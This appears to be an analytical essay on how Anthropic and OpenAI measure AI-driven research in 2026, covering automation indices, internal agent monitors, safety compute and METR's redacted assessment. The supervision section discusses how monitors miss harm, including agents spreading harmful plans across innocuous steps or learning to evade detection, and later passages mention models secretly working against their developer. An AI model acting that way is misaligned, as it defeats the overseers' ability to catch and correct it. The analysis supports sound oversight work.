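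In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development (AL4), up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5, so at least 64% was at AL3. Ghaffary, in Bloomberg's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that Claude "collaborates" on about 90% of the staff's work, which blurs the distinction between AL3 and AL4 that the index was built to draw.

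The rise from under 1% to 26% may exaggerate the change in Claude's contribution, because the scale has discrete levels. For example, in February Claude might have been able to do 70% of a certain kind of task reliably, with people putting the pieces together. If a better model could do 85% and put the pieces together itself, every task of that kind would move from AL3 to AL4 at once. Claude's contribution would have grown by about a fifth, while the share of those tasks it led would have risen from 0% to 100%. The jump may still reflect a real change in how people work, since approving a result is a different job from assembling one.

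Work records are a better basis for measurement than the survey Anthropic used earlier in the year to argue that the risk from automated research was low. METR (2026) reviewed that argument in May and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and poorly framed, and earlier METR research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. The new index doesn't depend on staff estimating their own productivity, and its sample of 15,000 tasks is large. If it were a simple random sample, chance alone would move the 26% by less than one percentage point either way.

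Errors in the ratings could move the figure much further. If the rater mistook one in ten AL3 tasks for AL4 and made no other errors, the true share led by Claude would be about 19%, and rating more tasks wouldn't bring the published figure any closer to it. Claude is also an awkward choice of rater, because it has to judge whether Claude or a person led the work. The evidence it reads may be lopsided too, because an agent's actions are all logged, while a researcher can change her mind about an experiment without leaving a record.

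TecnoAndroid also reports that a comparison with a basket of tasks from January 2026 found no increase in wholly new kinds of work done by people. This is weak evidence against the expanding pie forecast, because half a year is a short time for a new kind of work to appear and be named. Anthropic will also need to keep making the comparison because, if people did move to new work missing from the January basket, Claude's share of the basket would keep rising while its share of the actual work might not.

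METR's review in May criticised Anthropic's argument for missing the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. If that happens, AL5 could stay at zero throughout the period that matters, so the current zero is little reassurance. AL5 may not stay at zero for long anyway, since in November METR saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon", The Indian Express reports.

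### Why 26% "led" is not a 26% speed-up

At AL4 somebody still has to pose the problem, supervise and approve the result, and all of that takes time. Assume for simplicity that the index measures shares of the time people would have needed without AI, and that AI saves time only on the work it leads. If s is the time people spend on that work as a fraction of the time it used to take them, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ (0.74 + 0.26 × s).

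If supervision takes no time (s = 0), staff work 1.35 times as fast. If it takes half as long as doing the work (s = 0.5), they work 1.15 times as fast. If checking an unfamiliar result takes as long as producing it (s = 1), they save no time, even though Claude led 26% of the work.

In practice, Claude also helps with the work at AL3. If people now need half as much time as before for that 64%, a quarter as much for the 26%, and the same amount for the rest, the total falls to 48.5% of the old time, a speed-up of slightly more than twofold. The same published index is therefore consistent with both no speed-up and a doubling of speed.

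The share can also rise because Claude does extra work that nobody would have done before. Suppose a team does 100 tasks a week and Claude leads one of them. If the team gives Claude 34 more tasks, such as rerunning old experiments with small variations, Claude's share rises from 1% to 26% (35 of 134 tasks), but the original 100 tasks take as long as they did before. Some of the extra experiments may be useful, but the index doesn't measure whether they are.

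Even if AI does save labour, research may not speed up by as much, as *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* also points out. Experiments still have to wait for chips, and at Anthropic new code has to wait for human review.

Bloomberg nevertheless called the 26% figure the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. The figure is good evidence that Anthropic has reorganised its work around Claude, but evidence of faster progress has to come from results over time, such as the index scores METR used to estimate that progress had become 1.9 times as fast.

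### Supervising 30,000 agents

In August, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Anthropic says an online monitor examines every action, usually within seconds, before the agent carries it out. The company analysed more than a billion agent decisions from that month and found that the monitor had blocked about one in 47,000.

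That tiny proportion still amounts to about 21,000 blocked decisions in the month, or nearly 700 a day. If all the decisions came from that platform, each of the 30,000 agents made one about every 80 seconds on average, day and night. People couldn't check them all, because reviewing a billion decisions at five seconds each would take about 8,700 people working full time for the month.

A second system reviews transcripts after the agents have acted and flags about 100,000 a week. These go through another round of automated review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases reach a person, or one in 2,000 of those flagged. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* gives the flag rate as one or two per thousand transcripts, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. A person therefore sees about one in every one or two million transcripts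 through this system.

These figures are hard to reconcile. At 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, August would have 220 to 440 million transcripts. Somewhat over a billion decisions that month would be only a few per transcript, and an agent that works for hours should make far more. Perhaps most transcripts are very short, or the two systems cover different activity. Readers would need definitions of "decision" and "transcript" before combining the two rates.

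The two systems can catch different things. A check before each action can stop an agent from doing obvious damage, but it has only seconds to decide, and some harmful plans consist of steps that look harmless one at a time. Anthropic says its monitoring is meant to catch both immediate threats and behaviour that develops gradually across several agents. After the swarm attack on Hugging Face, gradual behaviour deserves at least as much attention as immediate threats.

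None of the published rates reveals how much the monitors miss. If N is the number of decisions, h the number that are harmful, c the fraction of harmful decisions the monitor catches, and f the fraction of harmless ones it blocks by mistake, then

blocked = c × h + f × (N − h)

missed = (1 − c) × h.

Anthropic's figures supply N and the number blocked, which leaves h, c and f unknown. Very different situations produce the same block rate, as three invented cases with a billion decisions each show:

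| Harmful decisions | Fraction caught | False alarms | Blocked | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 21,000 | 21,000 | 0 |
| 20,000 | 95% | 2,000 | 21,000 | 1,000 |
| 200,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 21,000 | 180,000 |

In the first case the monitor stops only harmless work. In the second it works well, and in the third it misses nine-tenths of the harm. A company that published only the block rate would look equally safe in all three cases.

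The trend in the block rate is also hard to interpret. The rate could fall because the agents are behaving better, because they have learned to do harmful things in ways the monitor doesn't recognise, or because they are doing more routine work. A thousand extra decisions to open a file, for example, would lower the rate without making anything safer.

A company can estimate how many harmful decisions its monitor misses by having people review a random sample of the decisions it let through. In the third case above, a sample of 50,000 would contain about nine harmful decisions, while in the second it would most likely contain none. Finding none in a sample of that size would only show, with 95% confidence, that the monitor missed fewer than about 60,000 harmful decisions in the billion. Sabotage drills, which test the monitor with staged attacks, need fewer reviewers but cover only the kinds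 of harm that testers have thought of. A published catch rate from either method would be more useful than a more precise block rate.

The 50 cases a week are only part of the human supervision. Every task at AL4 is supposed to have a person who supervises it and approves the result, and that person may notice a problem long before any monitor does. But a task counts the same in the index whether that person reads the code line by line or approves it unread. The number 50 also doesn't show how much review the agents need. If 50 is just what the reviewers have time for, it would stay the same in a week with 500 serious cases. Measuring the oversight gap would require knowing how many cases deserved a person's attention and didn't get it.

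### Compute for safety

Anthropic's third measurement is the share of its research compute that goes to safety. In the week of 13 to 20 July, this was about 6% overall and about 12% within AI-driven research.

Together, the two percentages imply that AI-driven research used at most about half of the research compute, allowing for rounding. The headlines left this out. If AI-driven research had used more than half, its safety work alone would have exceeded 6% of the total. If it used a quarter, safety work made up 4% of the remaining research.

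It is hard to settle what counts as safety work. Ghaffary describes the shares as compute for "safety monitoring", while other reports describe them as compute for safety work in general, which would include research on how to make models safe. This matters because a company could use a lot of compute to monitor its current agents and very little to research how to control more capable ones. Some training also makes a model both safer and easier to sell, such as training it to follow instructions more faithfully, and the company can count that compute as safety work or as product development. Anthropic calls its estimates conservative, which suggests that it left out doubtful cases. Another company could include them and report 15% without doing any more safety work.

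OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows the compute used for reinforcement learning on Astra, a new model that OpenAI later restricted because of its possible abilities in cyberattacks. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of that compute went to runs meant to test improvements in safety and security, but on a chart of compute by model, those runs look like work on a more powerful system.

Compute is also a poor measure of effort. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic cautions that safety research can take a lot of time without needing as much computing power as training a frontier model. Ten people reading transcripts for a month use almost no compute. A single week is also a small sample. Suppose safety takes 6 units out of 100 and a training run takes 40. When the run ends and its chips sit idle or go to customers, safety's share rises from 6% to 10% with no additional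 safety work. An average over a quarter would be harder to distort, either by accident or by choosing a good week.

Still, changes in how a company allocates its compute can be informative. On 7 August OpenAI imposed further restrictions on Astra, and in the following week the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decline. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had previously used about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%, whereas a figure for the restricted models alone would have looked like a dramatic slowdown. OpenAI sensibly concludes that compute under new controls moves to other uses, and that discussions about the pace of progress should cover those uses.

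### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 Sam Altman said it was plausible that OpenAI would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028 (quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*). On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

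This is a milestone, which is either reached or not, whereas Anthropic's index can rise one point at a time. A milestone is easier to announce than an index but harder to check. The definition doesn't set a success rate, so a system that completes such tasks one time in ten meets it, as does one that completes them nine times in ten. It also doesn't limit how much human direction the system can receive.

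The supporting evidence is more informative than the claim. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and found that success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. But over the last six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. These tasks are much shorter than "a few days". OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which probably removed many of the messier ones.

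The figure that drew most attention was 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in OpenAI's research organisation, as of mid-August. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the human total. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The unit makes the number less startling. An agent-workday is eight hours, so one agent running around the clock does three a day, and a research organisation with roughly one such agent per person would reach 3.1. Time an agent spends stuck in a loop counts as much as time it spends making a discovery, and a faster model lowers the total by finishing early.

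Spending has the same weakness. OpenAI's median researcher uses more than $600 of AI output a day at the prices customers pay, and the top 10% use more than $7,000. If OpenAI halved its prices, both figures would halve even if researchers used the same amount of AI.

Some of the less impressive numbers are better evidence. High-level planning is still a very small fraction of what the agents write, which fits OpenAI's statement that people set its research priorities. Researchers are posting fewer requests in one of the main channels where they ask other teams for technical help, and one team has stopped holding help sessions. Nobody set up that channel to measure automation, so people had little reason to influence the count. The decline suggests that agents now solve many of the small technical problems that used to hold researchers up, but it doesn't show how much time this saves.

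### Comparing figures that companies produce themselves

Anthropic used Epoch AI's levels to rate how far Claude had led each task, while OpenAI used Epoch AI's list of tasks to sort its agents' output by type. Their figures therefore can't be compared.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Extent of automation | Claude leads 26% of the work | Agent output sorted by kind of task |
| Agent activity | About 30,000 agents at once on one platform | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday |
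| Human involvement | About 50 flagged cases a week reach a person | Over half of successful 4–8 hour tasks needed an intervention |
| Compute | 6% of research compute for safety | Shifts between models after new restrictions |

Converting one measure into the other requires knowing what each company counts. If Anthropic's 30,000 agents run all day, they perform 90,000 agent-workdays daily. Assuming a research staff of 3,000 for illustration, that would be 30 per person, about ten times OpenAI's ratio. The gap might be real, or one company might count idle agents while the other counts only active ones. OpenAI also defines "researcher" broadly, as anyone in its research organisation, including people who manage projects.

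Anthropic argues that other developers could publish comparable figures regularly, but acknowledges that developers have no standard method for doing so. Epoch AI intended its list of sixty tasks as a common vocabulary, and it could become one. If two companies rated the same tasks on the same scale, readers could see where their ratings differed. Yet Epoch AI warns that AI systems might eventually make progress in ways that don't resemble human research, which would make some human tasks irrelevant. For instance, AI systems that communicate differently may never need to write a memo summarising their findings. A standard would need revising as the work changed, and each revision would make past figures harder to compare with present ones.

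The companies also have reasons to prefer some answers to others. A high automation figure impresses investors and recruits. It also supports Anthropic's policy position, since Amodei's main reason for pacing is that AI is helping to build AI. A company that wanted no new rules might prefer a low automation figure. Every company benefits from a high figure for safety. A company can look both advanced and careful. For example, Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI published its progress over the same weekend as an essay in which its chief scientist described growing dangers and hoped the industry would slow down.

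Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) criticizes OpenAI for setting the goal, writing the definition, taking the measurements and publishing the grade. This is fair, and most of it also applies to Anthropic, although Anthropic took its scale from somebody else. The figures could still be true. Those that don't make the companies look good deserve the most trust, such as the 6% of compute for safety or the interventions in more than half of OpenAI's successful longer tasks. The 26% deserves less trust until people outside Anthropic have rated a random sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. They should also rate some of February's tasks, in case the standard changed when Claude was upgraded.

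Anthropic says it will give embedded evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, and that they will monitor figures like these. The compute shares are an obvious place to start because they depend heavily on how compute is classified. Globaia, summarising METR's November assessment, reports that Anthropic had earlier planned a check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety, but dropped it before METR had reached any conclusions.

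## Having outsiders check a company's figures

Anthropic and OpenAI defined, collected and published their own figures on automation. Checking them requires the companies' records, and each company decides who sees its own. The most thorough outside check of a frontier developer's pace so far is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR saw a lot of internal data, but Anthropic could remove anything non-public from the published version.

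### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models had begun to improve faster, how much of any acceleration was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to hold back further progress. Its staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, or roughly half a year of one person's work in total.

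Anthropic provided most of the data METR asked for. In a summary that thezvi quotes, METR lists, among other things:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and answers
- the history of efficiency gains in pretraining, reinforcement learning and running the models
- training compute in many areas
- headcount, and which staff were responsible for which advances
- code output, spending on AI agents, and surveys of how much staff thought AI helped them
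- internal documents on research that AI had done autonomously

METR also held about fifteen interviews with key staff. The topics were fixed in advance and excluded the most sensitive ones. In a few cases, Anthropic refused to share relevant information.

Two Anthropic researchers worked closely with METR throughout, collecting data, doing some of the analysis and commenting on METR's work. METR believed these two knew more about measuring acceleration than anyone else at the company. Their help probably kept METR from misreading unfamiliar records, but it also let the company under assessment choose some of the evidence, whereas a financial auditor would normally choose which invoices to inspect.

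METR is funded by donations and took no payment. Anthropic gave it free use of its models in the form of tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. METR says in *Featured Research*, on its website, that it uses tokens from AI companies for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so the gift has some value beyond any one assessment. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

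The need for access probably puts more pressure on METR than the tokens do, because METR could look for another donor but only Anthropic can show it Anthropic's records. METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect whether companies give it access again.

### Twice as fast, within wide limits

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's index of benchmark results. METR's estimates vary a good deal with the method, and Anthropic had reported lower figures in two system cards shortly before.

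| Source of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 |
| Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7 |
| METR's main estimate from the AECI | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

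At 1.9 times the old rate, nearly 23 months' worth of progress happens in a year, which is why many headline writers described two years of progress in one.

The 95% interval describes the uncertainty within one method of analysis. Changing the method extends the range down to 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration. The finding of a doubling therefore depends on METR's judgement about which method is best, and NewsBreak's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports some disagreement within METR's team.

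Including other developers' models lowers the estimate from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations from METR. The earlier figures for Anthropic's models may have been too low, which would make the later gains look larger than they were. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case 1.9 could be right for Anthropic and the rivals' scores would be misleading. A modest change in the old rate can produce this difference. For example, a current gain of 28.5 points a year is 1.9 times an old rate of 15 points, but about 1.4 times an old rate of 20.

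METR gives other reasons for caution. The index covers well-specified tasks that a computer or language model can grade, and progress on messier work may have been slower. The newest models score close to the maximum on many of Anthropic's benchmarks, so those scores are less informative. Progress may also have been unusually slow during METR's baseline period. However, METR thinks its figure could soon be too low if AI takes over more research tasks and speeds up progress further.

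The estimate is more credible because METR didn't expect it. According to thezvi, the team had not anticipated a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, whose formula Kwa used to relate labour to research speed, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### Ruling out bigger training runs

If Anthropic had progressed faster only by paying for bigger training runs, the result would be weak evidence about AI research automation. METR says it is confident that this did not happen.

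Training compute was already growing before October 2025, and that growth contributed to the earlier rate of progress. Compute could explain an acceleration only if it had started growing faster. As an invented example, suppose compute had been growing fourfold a year and accounted for half of the yearly gain in scores, with better methods accounting for the rest. For compute alone to double the total gain, its contribution would have to triple. If each fourfold increase adds the same number of points, Anthropic would need three such increases a year, or 64-fold growth in its training runs. A change on anything like that scale would be hard to miss in the company's records, which METR had.

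Anthropic later said that most of its 2026 releases took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which gives outsiders a little support. The statement doesn't cover the unreleased models that raised METR's estimate, so the public still depends on METR for those.

Even with training compute ruled out, AI isn't the only possible cause of the acceleration. Anthropic might also have hired more researchers, given them more chips for experiments or found better data. METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role when progress first sped up in late 2025. It guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain.

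That 80% refers to the acceleration, not to all of Anthropic's progress. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the extra is 0.9, and AI accounts for 80% of that, or 0.72. Without AI, progress would be about 1.18 times as fast as before, so AI would be making Anthropic's progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be (1.9 ÷ 1.18). The same calculation gives about 1.2 if the overall speed-up is really 1.3, and about 2.1 if it is 3.

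Staff told METR that the speed-up came mainly from AI helping people, and that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon. Making progress 1.6 times as fast is a big change for a company, but the AI still needs people to direct it. If it stopped needing them, the past rate of progress would be a poor guide to the future rate.

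### Staff who feel twelve times as productive

Anthropic's employees gave a much higher number. In informal Slack polls, users of its most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, The Indian Express reports. A few months earlier, users of Mythos 5 had put the gain at about half that. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because a gain for one person is not a gain for the whole company.

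The twelvefold and twofold figures can both be right if employees were thinking mainly of the work they use AI for. Suppose that before AI, a researcher spent 30 hours of a 40-hour week writing code, running analyses and drafting, and the other 10 in meetings, deciding what to try, and checking results. If AI makes the first kind of work 12 times as fast, that work takes 2.5 hours, but the second kind still takes 10. She can then produce a week's former output in 12.5 hours, which makes her 3.2 times as productive overall (40 ÷ 12.5).

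Her company speeds up by less than that, because her experiments still need chips. The formula Kwa borrowed from Greenblatt amounts here to raising the gain in labour to the power of about 0.57:

research speed = 3.2^0.57 ≈ 1.9.

If everyone at the company works as she does and compute grows no faster than before, twelvefold gains on three-quarters of the work make research 1.9 times as fast. This is close to METR's estimate because of the hours I chose. With 20 hours of meetings and checking, research would be only 1.4 times as fast.

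The figures would conflict if employees really did all their work 12 times as fast, because the same formula would give a company-wide speed-up of about fourfold, well above anything METR considered likely. People are also poor judges of their own productivity, as METR's early 2025 trial showed.

The researcher's estimate of how much AI helps has doubled since Mythos 5, but she gets only 20% more done. When AI made the 30 hours of her work that it helps with six times as fast, she could do what used to be a week's work in 15 hours. At twelve times as fast, it takes her 12.5 hours, because most of her time now goes on work AI doesn't speed up.

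### What METR could not publish

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR could state its main conclusions, disclose the redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the missing material.

The published version includes a table of what METR saw but could not describe. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much better the training methods have become), details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts. Even the detailed description of the data is missing, and the list of records above comes from a summary that Anthropic allowed. Readers also get no figures for how much each stage of training has sped up, or how much AI contributed to each speedup.

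METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together. Readers can't compare this evidence with evidence from elsewhere and reach their own view, so METR concedes that the report is not transparent about its evidence and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

The redactions make some findings harder to check than others. Readers can compare the estimate of 1.9 with the figures in Anthropic's system cards, and a public chart shows the index results for unreleased models. They have much less information for checking the claim that AI caused most of the acceleration. METR's statement that it saw no significant bottleneck to progress over the next 12 months is the hardest to assess, although it may matter most for what governments do next. METR changed its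 view of the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and it has little confidence in its current view. Outsiders who lack those details can't tell whether that view is right.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Access also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its internal ones. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) told investors that Anthropic believed the work was not yet moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

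The private version of Anthropic's report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate of the acceleration was just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

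The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess but left out the uncertainty. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, and nobody can measure the speed of research that precisely. Readers of the public report would have thought Anthropic had found the figure to be below two, when the private report said it was about two and might be higher. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

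METR's later estimate of 1.9 does not settle who was right about August, because it compares the growth of benchmark scores with their past growth, while the risk report's sentence compares research with AI to research without it. For that comparison, METR's guess about the role of AI implies about 1.6, with a range from well below two to slightly above it. The case for understatement depends on the private report and other internal data, which outsiders can't read.

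The wording mattered because Anthropic has thresholds for this kind of risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a comment that thezvi quotes. It looked to her as though the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" had been crossed, based on METR's findings and Anthropic's safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy. When a company is that close to one of its own thresholds, outsiders should see the estimate and its range, not only whether the company thinks it has crossed the threshold.

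Anthropic's promised analysis of its own speed should address this. According to McCandlish's statement in ETV Bharat, it will cover where the company stands in relation to the Responsible Scaling Policy and what new safety and security measures it is taking. The analysis would be most useful if it gave the August estimate in full, since METR and Anthropic agree on the number but disagree about how to describe it.

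METR had found a different problem when it reviewed the previous risk report, from February. In that report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automated research. METR agreed but thought the report's evidence inadequate, and said it would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests supported it, as did the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. METR also found that Anthropic had mistakenly counted one missing answer in the staff survey as a "no".

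The February report also relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal tests of research ability and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR says in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it did not examine whether it was right to leave this material out. A careful reader of the report could have raised most of METR's May objections, such as the small size of the survey. However, readers who had only the public version could not have detected the August understatement.

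### Access, independence and freedom to publish

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team the lasting, employee-like access that Amodei had promised in September. This arrangement is separate from the acceleration assessment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need expertise, which includes knowing how tests go wrong, for example when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. They also need independence, so they cannot own shares in the company or depend on it for money or operations. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) gives the other two conditions as sufficient access and the freedom to publish without prior restrictions.

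METR had proposed its own terms the day before, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. Private interviews matter because employees are unlikely to contradict the company's account in front of a manager.

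Developers have agreed to quite different terms with different evaluators:

| Evaluator and task | Access | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR, review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report | The internal risk report only | Could block or redact the review, but redacted nothing |
| METR, acceleration at Anthropic | Internal data and about fifteen interviews | Could redact anything non-public, and redacted most of the best evidence |
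| METR, embedded team at Anthropic | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessment staff | Can't block publication, but can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories |
| SecureBio, chemical and biological section of the same risk report | A narrow investigation | Must approve publication |
| Apollo Research, subversion by OpenAI's models | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Can request redactions of confidential information |

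The formal terms are a poor guide to how much the public gets to read. Anthropic had its strongest rights over the misalignment review, yet Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, say that the company made no redactions and that its comments led only to minor changes. They worked from a single document and called their review relatively lightweight. The acceleration team saw far more, including far more that Anthropic wanted to keep private. Better access and fuller publication conflict, at least while the company has the final say over both.

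The new terms for METR's embedded team are an improvement. Anthropic can no longer redact information just because it is non-public, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators published, so negotiation seems to have achieved something. But Anthropic cites compute and training information as an example of what is too commercially sensitive to share. If the predefined categories cover that information, a future assessment of Anthropic's pace could lose much of the same evidence as the last one. Even the embedded team can't see details of model architecture, which could help explain why models are improving. SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish, so it doesn't yet have the freedom that Anthropic itself lists as a requirement.

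Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against the company. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, because they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Large banks get whole teams of examiners, whose members rotate. Krell would still rather have six evaluators than none, and METR managed to assess a question as narrow as the speed of progress with fewer than half as many. A more important difference is that Anthropic picks its evaluators, while a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners. Anthropic was also able to drop the planned check of its compute split partway through the acceleration assessment.

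OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Altman pledged in September. Apollo's team of six will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

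Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may reveal when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. The rule guards against rumour and honest mistakes. But it would have been awkward for METR at Anthropic, because METR's finding that AI mostly assists people and rarely works alone came at least partly from what staff said.

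OpenAI says the first assessments will focus on alignment and safeguards. They should help with questions its published figures leave open, such as how much its monitoring misses. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research have already spent three weeks on an exercise inside OpenAI, which found vulnerabilities in the system for monitoring its internal agents. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the system in use, but METR has not verified this. None of this work checks how fast OpenAI is progressing. Its log-perplexity curve and its claim to have built a research intern still rest on its own measurements.

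All of these arrangements depend on the developer's consent. thezvi supports journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks legislators should ask for METR's full report and whatever else the company knows. Legislators could then read the evidence on bottlenecks without publishing it, though they would need technical staff to interpret it and a way to keep it from leaking to Anthropic's competitors.

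## Deciding what can be published

Anthropic let METR publish METR's conclusions about the company's pace but removed most of the best evidence for them. Whether that was right depends on what the evidence would have revealed, and to whom. Companies have several reasons for keeping figures private, and some justify much less secrecy than others.

### What a figure gives away

The most familiar reason to withhold information is that disclosing it helps competitors. In 2025, opponents of SB 53, a California bill requiring large developers to publish safety policies, said it would force companies to reveal trade secrets. According to Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass*, they mostly said this in the sponsoring senator's office, not in public.

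A competitor learns more from a figure that describes a method than from one that describes a result. A rival can use a benchmark score to see how far behind it is, which might affect how much it spends. It could use a breakdown of gains by training stage to decide where to direct its research. If a developer revealed that reinforcement learning produced four-fifths of last year's gains, a rival using most of its research chips for pretraining could move them to reinforcement learning without paying for any of the experiments.

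Helping rivals go faster may also harm everyone else if AI is already advancing too quickly for safety work to keep up. This is usually a reason to withhold the same figures that a company would withhold for commercial reasons, but safety methods are an exception. A better way to catch sabotage has commercial value, yet a company worried about public safety would want its rivals to copy it.

Some details would help attackers, such as a list of actions that a company's monitor misses. The public can learn that such weaknesses exist without learning where they are. For example, METR announced in March 2026 that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and had found several new vulnerabilities. An attacker would learn little about how to evade a monitor from its overall catch rate, so security is a poor reason to withhold that figure.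 A very low rate might, however, encourage people to try.

Staff privacy is a good reason to remove names. METR's data from Anthropic showed which employees were responsible for which advances, and publishing that would invade their privacy and show recruiters whom to target. Averages for very small teams can also expose individuals, but privacy doesn't justify hiding a company-wide average.

Companies rarely admit to withholding a figure because it would embarrass them. The test is whether they would have published the figure if it had been flattering. Outsiders can't apply this test, but an evaluator who has read the redacted passages can at least say whether most of them were unfavourable.

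### Anthropic's redactions and OpenAI's curve

Sam McCandlish, the officer in charge of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, defended the redactions on the day METR's report came out. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat, he accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he said that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks METR worries about. He called this a tradeoff and thought Anthropic had made the right decision, though it was still assessing the pros and cons.

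The roadmap argument is plausible for much of the missing material, such as how much each stage of training had improved and which bottlenecks might come next. But as AI speeds up a company's research, the recipe becomes more dangerous and the public's need to see the evidence grows, so the case for secrecy is strongest when secrecy does the most harm. Because McCandlish's two reasons both favour redaction, outsiders can't tell whether the safety concern alone would have been enough.

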